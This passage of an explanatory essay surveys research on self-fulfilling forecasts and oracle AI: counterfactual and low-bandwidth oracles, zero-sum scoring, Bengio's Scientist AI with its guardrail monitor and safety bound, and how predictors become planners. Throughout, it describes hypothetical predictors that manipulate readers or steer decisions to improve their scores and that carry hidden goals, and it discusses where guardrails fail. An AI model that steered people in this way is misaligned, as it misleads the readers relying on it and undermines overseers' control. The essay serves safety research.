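Armstrong and O'Rourke leave the scoring rule alone and change which answers count. Their *counterfactual oracle* receives a question about some measurable quantity $F$, such as a company's profit, and gives an answer $o$. A random draw then decides what happens to the answer. With some small probability the system erases it before anyone reads it, waits for the true value of $F$, and pays the oracle a proper score. Otherwise the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

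$$R = I_E\, S(F, o)$$

where $S$ is the scoring rule and $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure $E$ happened and 0 if it didn't. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, since the oracle's reward is already settled by the time anyone sees it. The only way to do well is to report the expected value of $F$ in a world where nobody reads the report.

This is an elegant solution, but the oracle learns only from erased answers. If 1% of answers are erased, 10,000 questions yield 100 scored examples, and on those 100 occasions people have to manage without a forecast. They also have to carry out whatever the question was about. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment after the answer is erased, or there will be no outcome to score. The automatic scoring system also has to be safe from manipulation.

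The method also depends on people not responding to an erased answer by asking another oracle. If they do, the first oracle's best answer describes a world where everyone has read and been influenced by the second one's forecast. Asking a second oracle would be hard to prevent if several companies were selling forecasts.

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, proposes a design that avoids real erasures. A learning system builds a model of the world from past observations. The designers then make an altered copy, the planning world, in which users always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that would score best in the planning world and displays it in the real one. Users always get a forecast, but the learning system must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without any record of them doing so. Holtman suggests using occasions when the screen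 showed an answer to an unrelated question, which told people just as little about the current one. The problem of the second oracle remains. The design also depends on the learned model being right about a situation it never observed, and Holtman presents no experiment on that.

Even a perfect counterfactual forecast can mislead its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle for the profits of 26 invented companies. When investors read a forecast, the company's profit becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If the profit would have been 6 with no one reading the forecast, the oracle correctly forecasts 6, but once investors read it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. During training, the oracle's error fell to zero on answers that were erased before anyone read them, but not on the answers people read.

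Suppose an investor should buy the company's shares only if its profit will exceed 7. If she believes the forecast of 6, she passes up a good investment. A corrected forecast of 7.8 would still be inaccurate, because publishing it would raise the profit to 8.88. The self-consistent forecast, which equals the profit that results from publishing it, is 10.5.

A counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody published its forecast, can also mislead the people who read it. Suppose that without a forecast, 80 patients would go to a clinic in the west and 20 to a clinic in the east. The oracle correctly predicts a short queue in the east. Half of the western patients read this and switch, which leaves 40 patients in the west and 60 in the east. Everyone who followed the forecast is now in the longer queue.

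For some questions, though, it is more useful to predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Holtman notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies, like the forecast of heatwave deaths that led a city to open cooling centres. A counterfactual forecast also serves a reader whose own reaction hardly affects the outcome, provided that few others see it. Forecasts that many people read and act on are the ones that most need correcting for their effects.

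Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. It has to be rewarded for each answer separately, or it might give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. The short list limits the damage the oracle can do, but doesn't remove its incentive to steer. If the list contains company names and the question is whose shares will rise most this week, the oracle may do best by naming the company whose shares its answer will raise the most.

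### Forecasts for each possible decision

If a forecast affects the outcome only by changing what somebody decides, it seems natural to ask for a separate forecast for each option. Economists have proposed doing this with *decision markets*, in which traders bet on what would follow from each option and a decision maker uses the prices to choose. The problem is that only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested.

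*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm, who identified the problem in 2010. In a medical version, a patient is choosing between two treatments, the first with a 50% chance of curing her and the second with a 25% chance. She asks a forecaster about both, takes the one with the better forecast, and scores the forecaster on that treatment's outcome using the logarithmic rule. If the forecaster is honest, she takes the first treatment and its expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports 20% for the first treatment and 25% for the second, she takes the second and its expected score rises to −0.56, because the second treatment's outcome is less uncertain. The false forecast halves her chance of a cure, and nobody can check it against an outcome because she never takes the first treatment.

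Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can remove the incentive to steer if it treats all outcomes alike and the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Later proposals each drop one of these conditions.

One solution, which Chen and colleagues worked out in 2011, is to choose at random, giving every option some chance. Suppose the patient takes the treatment with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and multiplies the forecaster's score for the rarely chosen treatment by 100 to make up for its rarity. The forecaster then does best by being honest about both. But the patient has to be willing to take the worse treatment when it is drawn, and few people could commit to that if it were disastrous. Hudson adds that when developers use this method to train a model, very small probabilities require very large amounts of data.

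Oesterheld and Conitzer instead let the expert choose the action and reward the expert in proportion to how good the result is for the decision maker. She gets the best action, but only if she can specify exactly how good each outcome would be. This also gives up the separation between forecast and decision, because a system rewarded for good outcomes is designed to plan.

Hudson's own remedy keeps the decision with the patient and uses at least two forecasters. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

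$$S_i = s(p_i, y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_j, y)$$

Here $s$ is a strictly proper scoring rule, $p_i$ is forecaster $i$'s forecast for the option taken, $y$ is the outcome, and $n$ is the number of forecasters. The forecasters' scores always add up to zero. Pushing the patient toward a more predictable treatment no longer raises a forecaster's score, because it makes the outcome equally predictable for all of them.

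Suppose that both forecasters lie and report 20% for the first treatment. She takes the second, and both get zero. If one of them switches to an honest 50%, and she believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment, she takes the first. The honest forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −0.69 and the liar's is −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 and the liar loses 0.22. Each forecaster therefore does better by abandoning the joint lie if the other keeps to it. A forecaster that exaggerated how well the second treatment works would lose in the same way. Hudson proves that she ends up with the treatment she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and that among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this.

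The theorem assumes all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which no real forecaster does. The patient also has to commit to believing the more favourable forecast when the two disagree, or to another rule that preserves the incentives. The basic version gives the forecasters little reason to be careful about options she is unlikely to take. If the options are too broad, the forecasters regain some influence. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks about restaurants but not dishes. A forecaster can predict that he won't enjoy his lunch at one of them, which leads him to order something cheap there.

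Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained in the usual way on their own scores became more accurate about whichever action was chosen and less accurate about the actions overall, because they steered the choice toward actions with predictable results. The simulated decision maker's gains levelled off early. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and gains both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed much of the manipulation from models that had already learned it. It worked best when the two competing forecasts came from the same network with different parts randomly switched off. Hudson calls this a toy setting and says tests on real data are still needed.

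### Whether training produces such a forecaster

To get manipulation in that simulation, Hudson had to build it in. The training procedure calculated how each change in a forecast would alter the decision, and adjusted the model to take advantage of this. Ordinary training doesn't do that calculation, and the difference shows up in the mathematics. In the bank example, the rate at which the expected quadratic score rises with the forecast is

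$$4\big(f(p) - p\big) + 2f'(p)\,(2p - 1)$$

The first term is the gain from matching the current chance of a run, and the second is the gain from changing that chance. At the honest forecast of 90%, the first term is zero and the second is about 1.0, so a procedure that followed both terms would keep raising the forecast until it reached 100%. Ordinary retraining follows only the first term, because the outcomes it fits have already happened. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such training tends toward self-consistent forecasts, if it converges at all.

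Other training methods follow both terms. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that received a high reward. If the outputs are published forecasts and the reward is their score, the newspaper's system will shift towards forecasting 100%, because that scores higher than 90%. It needs no representation of banks or depositors to do this. The same happens if developers record the average score that follows each possible forecast and then use the forecast with the highest average. It can also happen when they choose training settings by how well the resulting models score in use, as in the population-based training that Krueger and colleagues studied.

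Hudson lists further ways steering could arise that don't depend on the outer training procedure. A model might learn to search internally through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score. Or a model trained only on historical data, which it could not influence, might behave differently once it is in use and its forecasts can affect outcomes.

People who discussed the Predict-O-Matic disagreed about how likely this is. An engineer in Demski's story argues that the machine doesn't represent its answer separately from the event it predicts, so it can't evaluate how the answer would affect the event. John_Maxwell (2019) suggests in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that the machine's model of the world might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, which makes accurate predictions, without identifying that object as the machine itself. Such a machine could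 forecast how people react to the Predict-O-Matic's announcements as it forecasts anything else, without treating the announcements as something it chooses.

This wouldn't rule out self-fulfilling prophecies. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that they can arise from an AI system with no awareness of its own situation, and the retrained bank forecasts show how. But those forecasts drift to 90% because the first model started at 70%, so developers could change the outcome by starting somewhere else. A system that publishes 100% because it scores best would go there from any starting point.

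*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that large language models may be safe to use as predictors. It defines a predictor as *myopic*, meaning that it makes each output the best prediction it can and never chooses an early output to make later ones easier to predict. The paper acknowledges that this is an assumption. It lists several things a language model might turn out to be, including a predictive model of the world, a loose collection of heuristics, and an agent that tries to maximise its long-run accuracy. A low loss on old records isn't enough to distinguish the predictive model from the agent, because steering could not have improved accuracy on those records.

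## The proposal to train a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Since accuracy on old records cannot distinguish a predictor from an agent, some researchers want to control the training so that nothing in it could favour an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has proposed such a system, called the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote, presents it as an alternative to the AI agents that the leading companies are building. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it, and in July 2026 he and colleagues published a mathematical argument for its safety.

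Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *disinterested* if its training gave it no stake in the outcomes that its predictions bring about. They take their inspiration from the laws of physics. An apple falls the same way no matter who is sitting under it, and a good enough simulator of physical law would predict the fall without any preference about where the apple lands.

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. It proposes a system with high intelligence, few affordances and almost no goal-directedness. Its standard for goal-directedness is strict enough that even a classifier has a preference if its makers give one class double weight. By that standard, a rain model trained on the 95th-percentile loss also has a preference, but an engineer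 who correctly labels its output as a 95th-percentile estimate isn't steering anyone.

### Separating claims from facts

Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next word of human text. People write to persuade, to sell things and to defend themselves, and they often write things that are false. A model that imitates their text may learn their aims along with their mistakes.

LawZero's remedy is *contextualization*, which turns every record into a true statement. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true. Each recorded claim carries its source and date. Only direct measurements, computation outputs and proven statements appear as plain facts. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio treats even the claims in a scientific paper as things somebody said.

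The predictor still has to learn which claims are true. A second trained component, the Explainer, suggests statements that could account for a record. Whenever someone has claimed X, its suggestions must include "X is true". The predictor gives each suggestion a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities so that together they explain the records better.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a levee is sound, and its builder says that it is. He would say this 95% of the time if the levee were sound and 60% of the time if it weren't, so his claim raises the chance to 0.76/(0.76 + 0.12), or 86%. If an inspector who passes 90% of sound levees and 10% of unsound ones also approves it, the chance rises to 98%. If the builder instead repeats his claim a thousand times, the chance stays at 86%, because once he has made the claim he would repeat it whether or not the levee was sound. Fornasiere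 and colleagues similarly argue that if the internet were flooded with posts saying the Earth is flat, a model should learn from them mostly about the people who post them.

The target of training is the *Bayesian posterior*, which applies this kind of updating to the whole dataset:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

Here $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records, and $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data, which favour simpler accounts of how the world works. $P_n(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ given $x$ after the data are taken into account. The predictor, $Q$, is a network that approximates $P_n$, which no computer could calculate exactly. Its training loss $J$ is zero only if $Q$ and $P_n$ agree on every question. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest, even if it is wrong, when it depends only on the prior, the data and the limits of the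 model, and not on what the answer would cause.

Separate code, called the *scaffold*, controls what leaves the system. It can release an answer, withhold it, or first use the predictor to estimate how likely releasing it is to cause harm. A predictor used for this check is called a *guardrail*, and *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes using it to monitor other companies' agents too. The scaffold withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm $H$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$, compared with giving no answer. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Doubling a 1% risk raises them by 0.70, and doubling a one-in-a-million risk raises them by 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block both answers. To avoid infinities, the designers also set a floor and treat any smaller probability as equal to it. With a floor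 of one in 100,000, the scaffold would release the answer that doubles the one-in-a-million risk, so the designers' choice of floor determines which risks are too small to count.

### Keeping consequences out of training

Consequence-invariant training forbids developers from rewarding, ranking or selecting a predictor based on the actual or expected effects of its released answers. The ban covers the loss, the update rule and the choice among saved copies of the model. It would have stopped the hypothetical flood agency from keeping whichever model did best over a year of use. Bengio adds that developers must not train a model to reduce the errors it predicts it will make after deployment, which would also reward steering.

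The predictor may still learn about consequences, because future outcomes can appear in training as things to predict. Bengio and colleagues would let no training signal flow back from a hypothetical release into the predictor, so training would not reward it for changing the chance of a bank run. One way to do this, they suggest, is to fit the predictor's beliefs about how the world works to the dataset alone and derive its beliefs about the future from them, without using errors about the future to adjust the underlying beliefs.

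An explicit ban might miss a preference hidden in a complicated loss, so they add a mathematical condition. Imagine a fair coin that someone will toss after deployment. If heads and tails trade names in every possible future, the past stays the same, and each future is as probable under the prior as the one it turns into. Let $\sigma$ be any reversible relabelling of futures with these two properties. A predictor is *consequence-invariant* if, for every such relabelling,

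$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x)$$

A training process is consequence-invariant if each update from one predictor to another is exactly as likely as the update between their relabelled versions. A loss that scored predictors better when their release made heads come up would fail this condition, because swapping the labels "heads" and "tails" would change the scores.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior meets the condition, because it depends only on the data and the prior, and relabelling changes neither. They impose the condition on the training process rather than on a half-trained network, which would fail it as soon as it made uneven errors. They concede that the condition is hard to check from a system's behaviour, and that nobody has yet worked out exactly how it relates to the explicit ban.

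### A forecast that moves a random walk

In the worked example, a marker starts at 0 on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the system publishes a probability that the marker will go right. That number becomes the true probability, except that it can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Every forecast from 1/4 to 3/4 is therefore self-consistent, and accuracy alone gives no reason to publish one instead of another.

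A planner could use this freedom to bring the marker to +3. It would publish 3/4 whenever the marker was left of +3, 1/4 whenever it was right of it, and 1/2 at +3. Each forecast would be correct, and in the long run the marker would spend 78% of its time within a step of +3.

Now relabel every future so that left and right trade places, both in the random noise that moves the marker and in the published forecasts. A consequence-invariant predictor has to satisfy

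$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z)$$

where $z$ is the marker's position. Whatever pull the forecasts exert at one position, they must exert the mirror-image pull at the opposite position. The table shows the published chance of a step to the right under three rules.

| Rule | At −4 | At −1 | At 0 | At +1 | At +4 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards +3 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | No |
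| Pull towards +3 and −3 equally | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Pull towards 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes |

A predictor that pulls towards +3 must pull just as hard towards −3, so the marker can't end up near +3 more than half the time.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection to a target that is its own mirror image, such as 0, and that protection also depends on how many equally likely alternatives a target has and whether the system's language can express them. If the marker moves around a circle of ten places from a random starting point, an invariant predictor can't favour any place, and each gets one chance in ten. They do not analyse how many such alternatives real events have. A bank's failure and its survival, for example, are rarely equally likely and have different effects on everything else, so swapping their labels does not turn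 one into the other.

The exception for 0 matters because it lets the forecaster score better by making the marker more predictable. The expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for a correct forecast of 1/2 and 0.19 for a correct forecast of 1/4 or 3/4. Publishing 3/4 to the left of 0 and 1/4 to the right therefore scores better than publishing 1/2 everywhere, and it passes the mirror test. The mirror symmetry only rules out a preference for right over left, so preventing this steering requires the explicit ban, which keeps scores earned after release out of training.

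The result also depends on the prior. In the example, the prior made every possible published forecast equally likely. If it had instead assigned probability 1 to the system always publishing 3/4, a predictor that always published 3/4 would have passed.

### The release code chooses among correct answers

The predictor learns to answer questions such as "What is the chance of a run on the bank if the system releases a forecast of 50%?" Bengio and colleagues treat the release as an *intervention*, as though an experimenter had set the number by hand. Otherwise the predictor could treat a 90% forecast as evidence that the bank was already weak, which would confuse the forecast's effect with the reasons for making it. An intervention may change the probabilities the predictor assigns to future events, but not to past ones.

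An answer $q$ is self-consistent if

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\, do(\text{release } q)\big)$$

In the bank-run example, only 10%, 60% and 90% pass this test. Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the system has to know how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes, and adding the results to the dataset.

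Since 10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct, the predictor has no basis for choosing among them. The scaffold chooses, using explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to release the answer with the lowest predicted chance of the harm $H$, which is 10% if $H$ is the bank's failure. If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can release the one closest to being so. For Sherlock Holmes, whose reaction makes every forecast wrong, the closest is 50%, which is still 50 points off, so publishing nothing seems better.

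Releasing the 10% forecast because the bank will then survive is steering, by the definition used so far, even though the forecast is correct. Withholding an accurate forecast because people would react badly to it is also steering. The design moves the steering from the network, where nobody can read it, to a short rule that people can read and dispute. In the town with the levee fund, a resident could find out why the system published 100% rather than 0%.

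This is an improvement, but people cannot check the choice just by reading the rule, because the rule compares harm estimates that come from the predictor. If the predictor underestimates the harm from one answer, the rule will release the wrong one, even if everyone approves of the rule. Withholding an answer can also have effects. For example, depositors who know that the system suppresses forecasts likely to cause bank runs may take its silence as bad news. Bengio and colleagues assume that saying nothing is the cautious option, and accept that cases where it isn't need separate analysis.

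### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training starts with a random network and moves towards the posterior, neither of which has coherent goals. But real training always stops somewhere in between, possibly at a network that does have goals.

For a given harm $H$, Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with never answering anything. The posterior $P_n$ supplies the probabilities for this test. Their main theorem is

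$$\nu_t\{Q \text{ is dangerous}\} \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step $t$. It is a probability because the starting weights and the data order are partly random. The right-hand side depends on sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share in a band. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, training would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor by step $t$.

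The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share at the start is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. An average over bands can't exceed the largest value in any band. The hard part is showing that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that the harms in question require many mistakes that fit together. The paper gives the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 critical moments for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper presents this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence matters because a single false belief, such as that flattery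 never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors held it, the dangerous share would be 1%. Similarly, according to an appendix to the paper, dangerous predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors lie in directions where a network can change a lot with little increase in loss.

The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that nothing in training favours the dangerous predictors, so training could find them only by accident. Bengio's talk compares this to winning at Go by chance. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, a random player wins with probability $10^{-200}$. But Go programs win constantly, because their developers train them to win. An accurate weather model is just as hard to find at random, and training finds one every time. Rarity by itself is therefore little protection, and the argument depends mostly on training not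 favouring dangerous predictors. It would be much weaker if training for accuracy did favour them, for instance if networks predicted planners best by learning to plan and then used that ability for ends of their own.

The parts of the argument have different standing.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The posterior treats relabelled futures alike | Proved |
| The chance of a dangerous predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, if a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists and training reaches only predictors that were possible at the start |
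| With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all questions people ask it | Assumed |
| The posterior itself would stay within the harm limit behind a guardrail | Assumed |
| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning inside the network | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small | Argued informally |

The assumption about the harm limit is substantial because the guardrail checks one answer at a time. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, and the effects added up, a 1% risk would rise to over 99% without any single answer looking suspicious.

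Bengio and colleagues propose a way to test the bound. Researchers would train many networks from different random starts, then look for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The 2026 paper reports no experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is testing each component at increasing scale. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while a full version trained from scratch would cost billions.

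### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

Training might produce a network that predicts well while internally pursuing a goal that was never rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would not have helped the network survive training, and that the network could do serious harm only by making many coordinated errors. Those errors would raise its loss, or the explanations it has to give would reveal its purpose.

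Readers of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* had argued over the same point on the forum LessWrong. A critic wrote that something equivalent to persistent goals could arise wherever a system's model of the world fails to match reality, even without a hidden motive. Another commenter answered that agents become more likely as training depends more on outcomes, over longer periods and with tighter feedback. This commenter placed a system trained only on its outputs at the safe end of that range, but agreed that an agent might still appear there by accident. The discussion then turned to the possibility that, if such training needs more computing power to reach the same ability, the extra power may bring back some of the agency.

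One participant also imagined drawing a network's weights at random until the network had a low loss, and doubted that people would consider this safer than ordinary training. In the later theorem, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is an upper limit on how often such a search would find a dangerous predictor. The commenter who defended the proposal seems right that training on outcomes makes agents more likely. But the theorem requires a limit on how likely they are without such training, and nobody in the discussion had one.

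A network might also encode information that doesn't appear in its outputs. The problem of extracting this information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Bengio says of his proposal that "we're not actually solving the ELK challenge". He offers a weaker guarantee, that people can trust the system when it is confident and should be careful when it isn't. For example, with enough computing power, its stated confidence should almost never exceed 95% when the posterior is below 90%. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the guardrail would check whether the probability of harm is below some limit. That question has a definite answer once the data and prior are fixed.

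This is enough for many uses, but the guarantee concerns the share of questions on which the system is overconfident, and that share could be tiny and still include the unfamiliar situations where people most need a guardrail. The explanations help only with knowledge that the network can put into words. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that other internal representations could contain beliefs that never appear in the explanations, and they rely on the argument that dangerous errors would have to be coordinated and are therefore rare.

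### Who decides what counts as a fact

The design depends on sorting text into facts and claims, and Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the sorting but no finished algorithm. Labeling nearly all text as claims keeps most false statements from being labeled as facts, but it leaves the network few direct examples of what "X is true" means. The network has to learn the meaning from the many claims that the truth of X helps to explain. It might instead learn that "X is true" means "experts would say X", which would fit most of the text about as well.

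Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning when asked which part of the programme might be hardest. He has arguments against it but can't rule it out, and suggests comparing the network's use of words with an ordinary language model's. His 2026 paper adds tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests would catch a network that used words inconsistently, but would be less likely to catch one that consistently reported expert opinion, except on questions where a measurement shows the experts are wrong.

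Even measurements can be wrong, as when a river gauge sticks, so someone has to decide whether to accept them. Rudner's question about how much evidence is enough therefore comes up again before training starts. The proposal recommends checking data quality and being more cautious where the data are doubtful.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critique of the earlier proposal, also doubts that a system can learn causes without acting, because several causal explanations can fit the same correlations. A commenter replied that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe them correctly. A better reply is that the dataset can include the results of past experiments. A predictor that reads the results of a randomised drug trial can learn what the drug does without giving it to anyone. It can't choose the next trial, though, so it may remain unsure about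 causes that nobody has tested.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound covers only harm that comes from a predictor's own hidden aims. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, however bad the results. They also exclude misuse of an honest predictor, data chosen to produce a harmful posterior, questions designed to trick the system, and groups of predictors that affect one another. The training run that produces a predictor may not use observations of what that predictor's answers caused, but later datasets may include them.

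The bound also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, which Bengio plans to build. He told Wiblin that the next step is to ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal, and to choose actions based on the answers. He believes that similar mathematics can make such an agent safe. Critics on LessWrong had already objected that a model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody plays its highest-rated moves.

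## Whether a predictor becomes a planner when its answers are searched

The chess objection applies well beyond chess, because once a model can predict the result of each available action, one extra line of code can choose between the actions.

### Three reservoir releases

Suppose a dam operator can release a small, medium or large amount of water before the rainy season. Releasing too little risks a flood, and releasing too much risks a shortage in summer. A predictor gives the chance of a flood and of a shortage for each release. The town puts the cost of a flood at $100 million and of a shortage at $40 million.

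| Release | Chance of flood | Chance of shortage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 12% | 2% | $12.8 million |
| Medium | 5% | 6% | **$7.4 million** |
| Large | 1% | 20% | $9.0 million |

At first an official chooses the release. She would normally pick the medium one, but this month a hospital has moved patients into a building on the flood plain. Neither the predictor nor the town's cost figures account for that, so she picks the large one. The predictor informed her decision, and nobody selected its percentages for their effect on her.

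Later the town replaces her with a rule:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a} \sum_y P\big(y \mid do(a)\big)\, C(y)$$

Here $a$ is a release, $y$ is an outcome and $C(y)$ is its cost. This is the planner's formula with costs in place of benefits. The rule opens the gates to the medium setting with or without the hospital. The predictor and the rule together make a planner because they choose a release for its expected outcome, even though the predictor's numbers have not changed.

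The goal comes from how much harm the town assigns to each outcome. If the town decides that a flood is more than 3.5 times as bad as a shortage, the rule switches to the large release. A saboteur could change the rule to pick the most harmful option instead of the least harmful, and it would then choose the small release using the same predictor.

Developers already build AI agents along these lines. *Social World Models* (2025) describes a method called Foresee and Act. An agent proposes an action, one language model predicts how other people might interpret it and what might happen next, and another revises the action based on that prediction. The method looks only one step ahead, which limits how much errors build up. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) describes predictors that estimate what an agent would observe if it took an action.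 It warns that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit in one prompt, so the predictor can miss what matters most, as the dam's predictor missed the hospital.

### The chess-move objection

According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, while a classifier trained only to match its data is not. A critic on LessWrong replied that a model trained to rate chess moves is a classifier or a player depending only on whether people call its outputs labels or moves.

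In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network to predict how the chess program Stockfish would score each legal move. By always playing the move with the highest predicted score, the network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people.

One answer to the objection is that the goal is in the search, where people can see it. Choosing the move with the *lowest* predicted rating would make the same network a terrible player.

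A defender of the proposal also argued in the same discussion that a planner's output depends on how people will respond to it, while a predictor's doesn't. Suppose the official announces that she will release half of whatever amount the system recommends. A planner that aims for 50 units will recommend 100, but a predictor's estimate of the flood risk from releasing 50 units stays at 5%. People can use such an announcement to test whether a system is planning, even if they can't look inside it.

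These answers are good, but the DeepMind network shows a gap in the first one. Stockfish is a planner that looks many moves ahead, and its ratings already measure how much a move helps to win. Deleting the rule that plays the top move would still leave a ranking that serves that one goal. The dam's table, by contrast, lists floods and shortages separately, and the reader decides how bad each would be. A predictor that outputs the chances of outcomes leaves more of the decision to its users than one that outputs ratings of actions.

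*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that users could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, perhaps by accident, if they kept asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carried out the answers. The critics thought this would be hard to avoid, because many people would like to ask such a system what code to put in a robot and then use that code. The defender agreed that running a predictor in a loop with the world could produce a dangerous agent, but pointed out that developers can choose not to do it, a choice they don't have in the same way when training itself has produced the agent.

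### Wide searches find the predictor's mistakes

The official can check three releases herself. But if operators can adjust the gates every hour, there are millions of possible schedules, and searching through many of them creates a problem even when the predictor is honest and unbiased.

Suppose every schedule would really cost $8 million, and the predictor's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million. The rule picks the schedule with the lowest predicted cost.

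| Schedules compared | Predicted cost of the winner, on average | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8.0 million | $8 million |
| 3 | $7.2 million | $8 million |
| 1,000 | $4.8 million | $8 million |
| 1,000,000 | $3.1 million | $8 million |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The winning schedule looks cheap because the search has found the one whose cost the predictor underestimates most. The effect is smaller in practice because the predictor usually makes similar errors on similar schedules. In this example the winner is no worse than the other schedules, but if a few of the million would burst the dam and the predictor failed to predict it, the rule could easily pick one of them.

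The measure of success can also be wrong. Hubinger and colleagues take an example from earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge, in which a model predicts what a set of cameras will show. If a planner always picks the action predicted to put the most happy people on camera, it may pick one that only makes people look happy on camera. The planner could make a terrible choice even if the predictions about the cameras were perfectly accurate. A narrow search is less likely to include an action that creates this false appearance.

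### Feeds that sort by predicted engagement

Social media companies use this combination on a huge scale. Twitter, now X, published part of its recommendation code in 2023. A model estimated the chance that a user would like a post, reply to it or report it, among other reactions. The code then multiplied each chance by a weight, added up the results and ranked the posts by their totals. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369.

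Here are two invented posts, scored on those three reactions alone.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.15 |
| Insult aimed at a political party | 5% | 4% | 0.05% | **0.38** |

The insult ranks first, although users are half as likely to like it and five times as likely to report it. The model was trained only to match past behaviour and has no preference for insults. The weights act as a utility function, and sorting the posts is a search. The ranking steers users because it selects what they see based on how they are expected to react.

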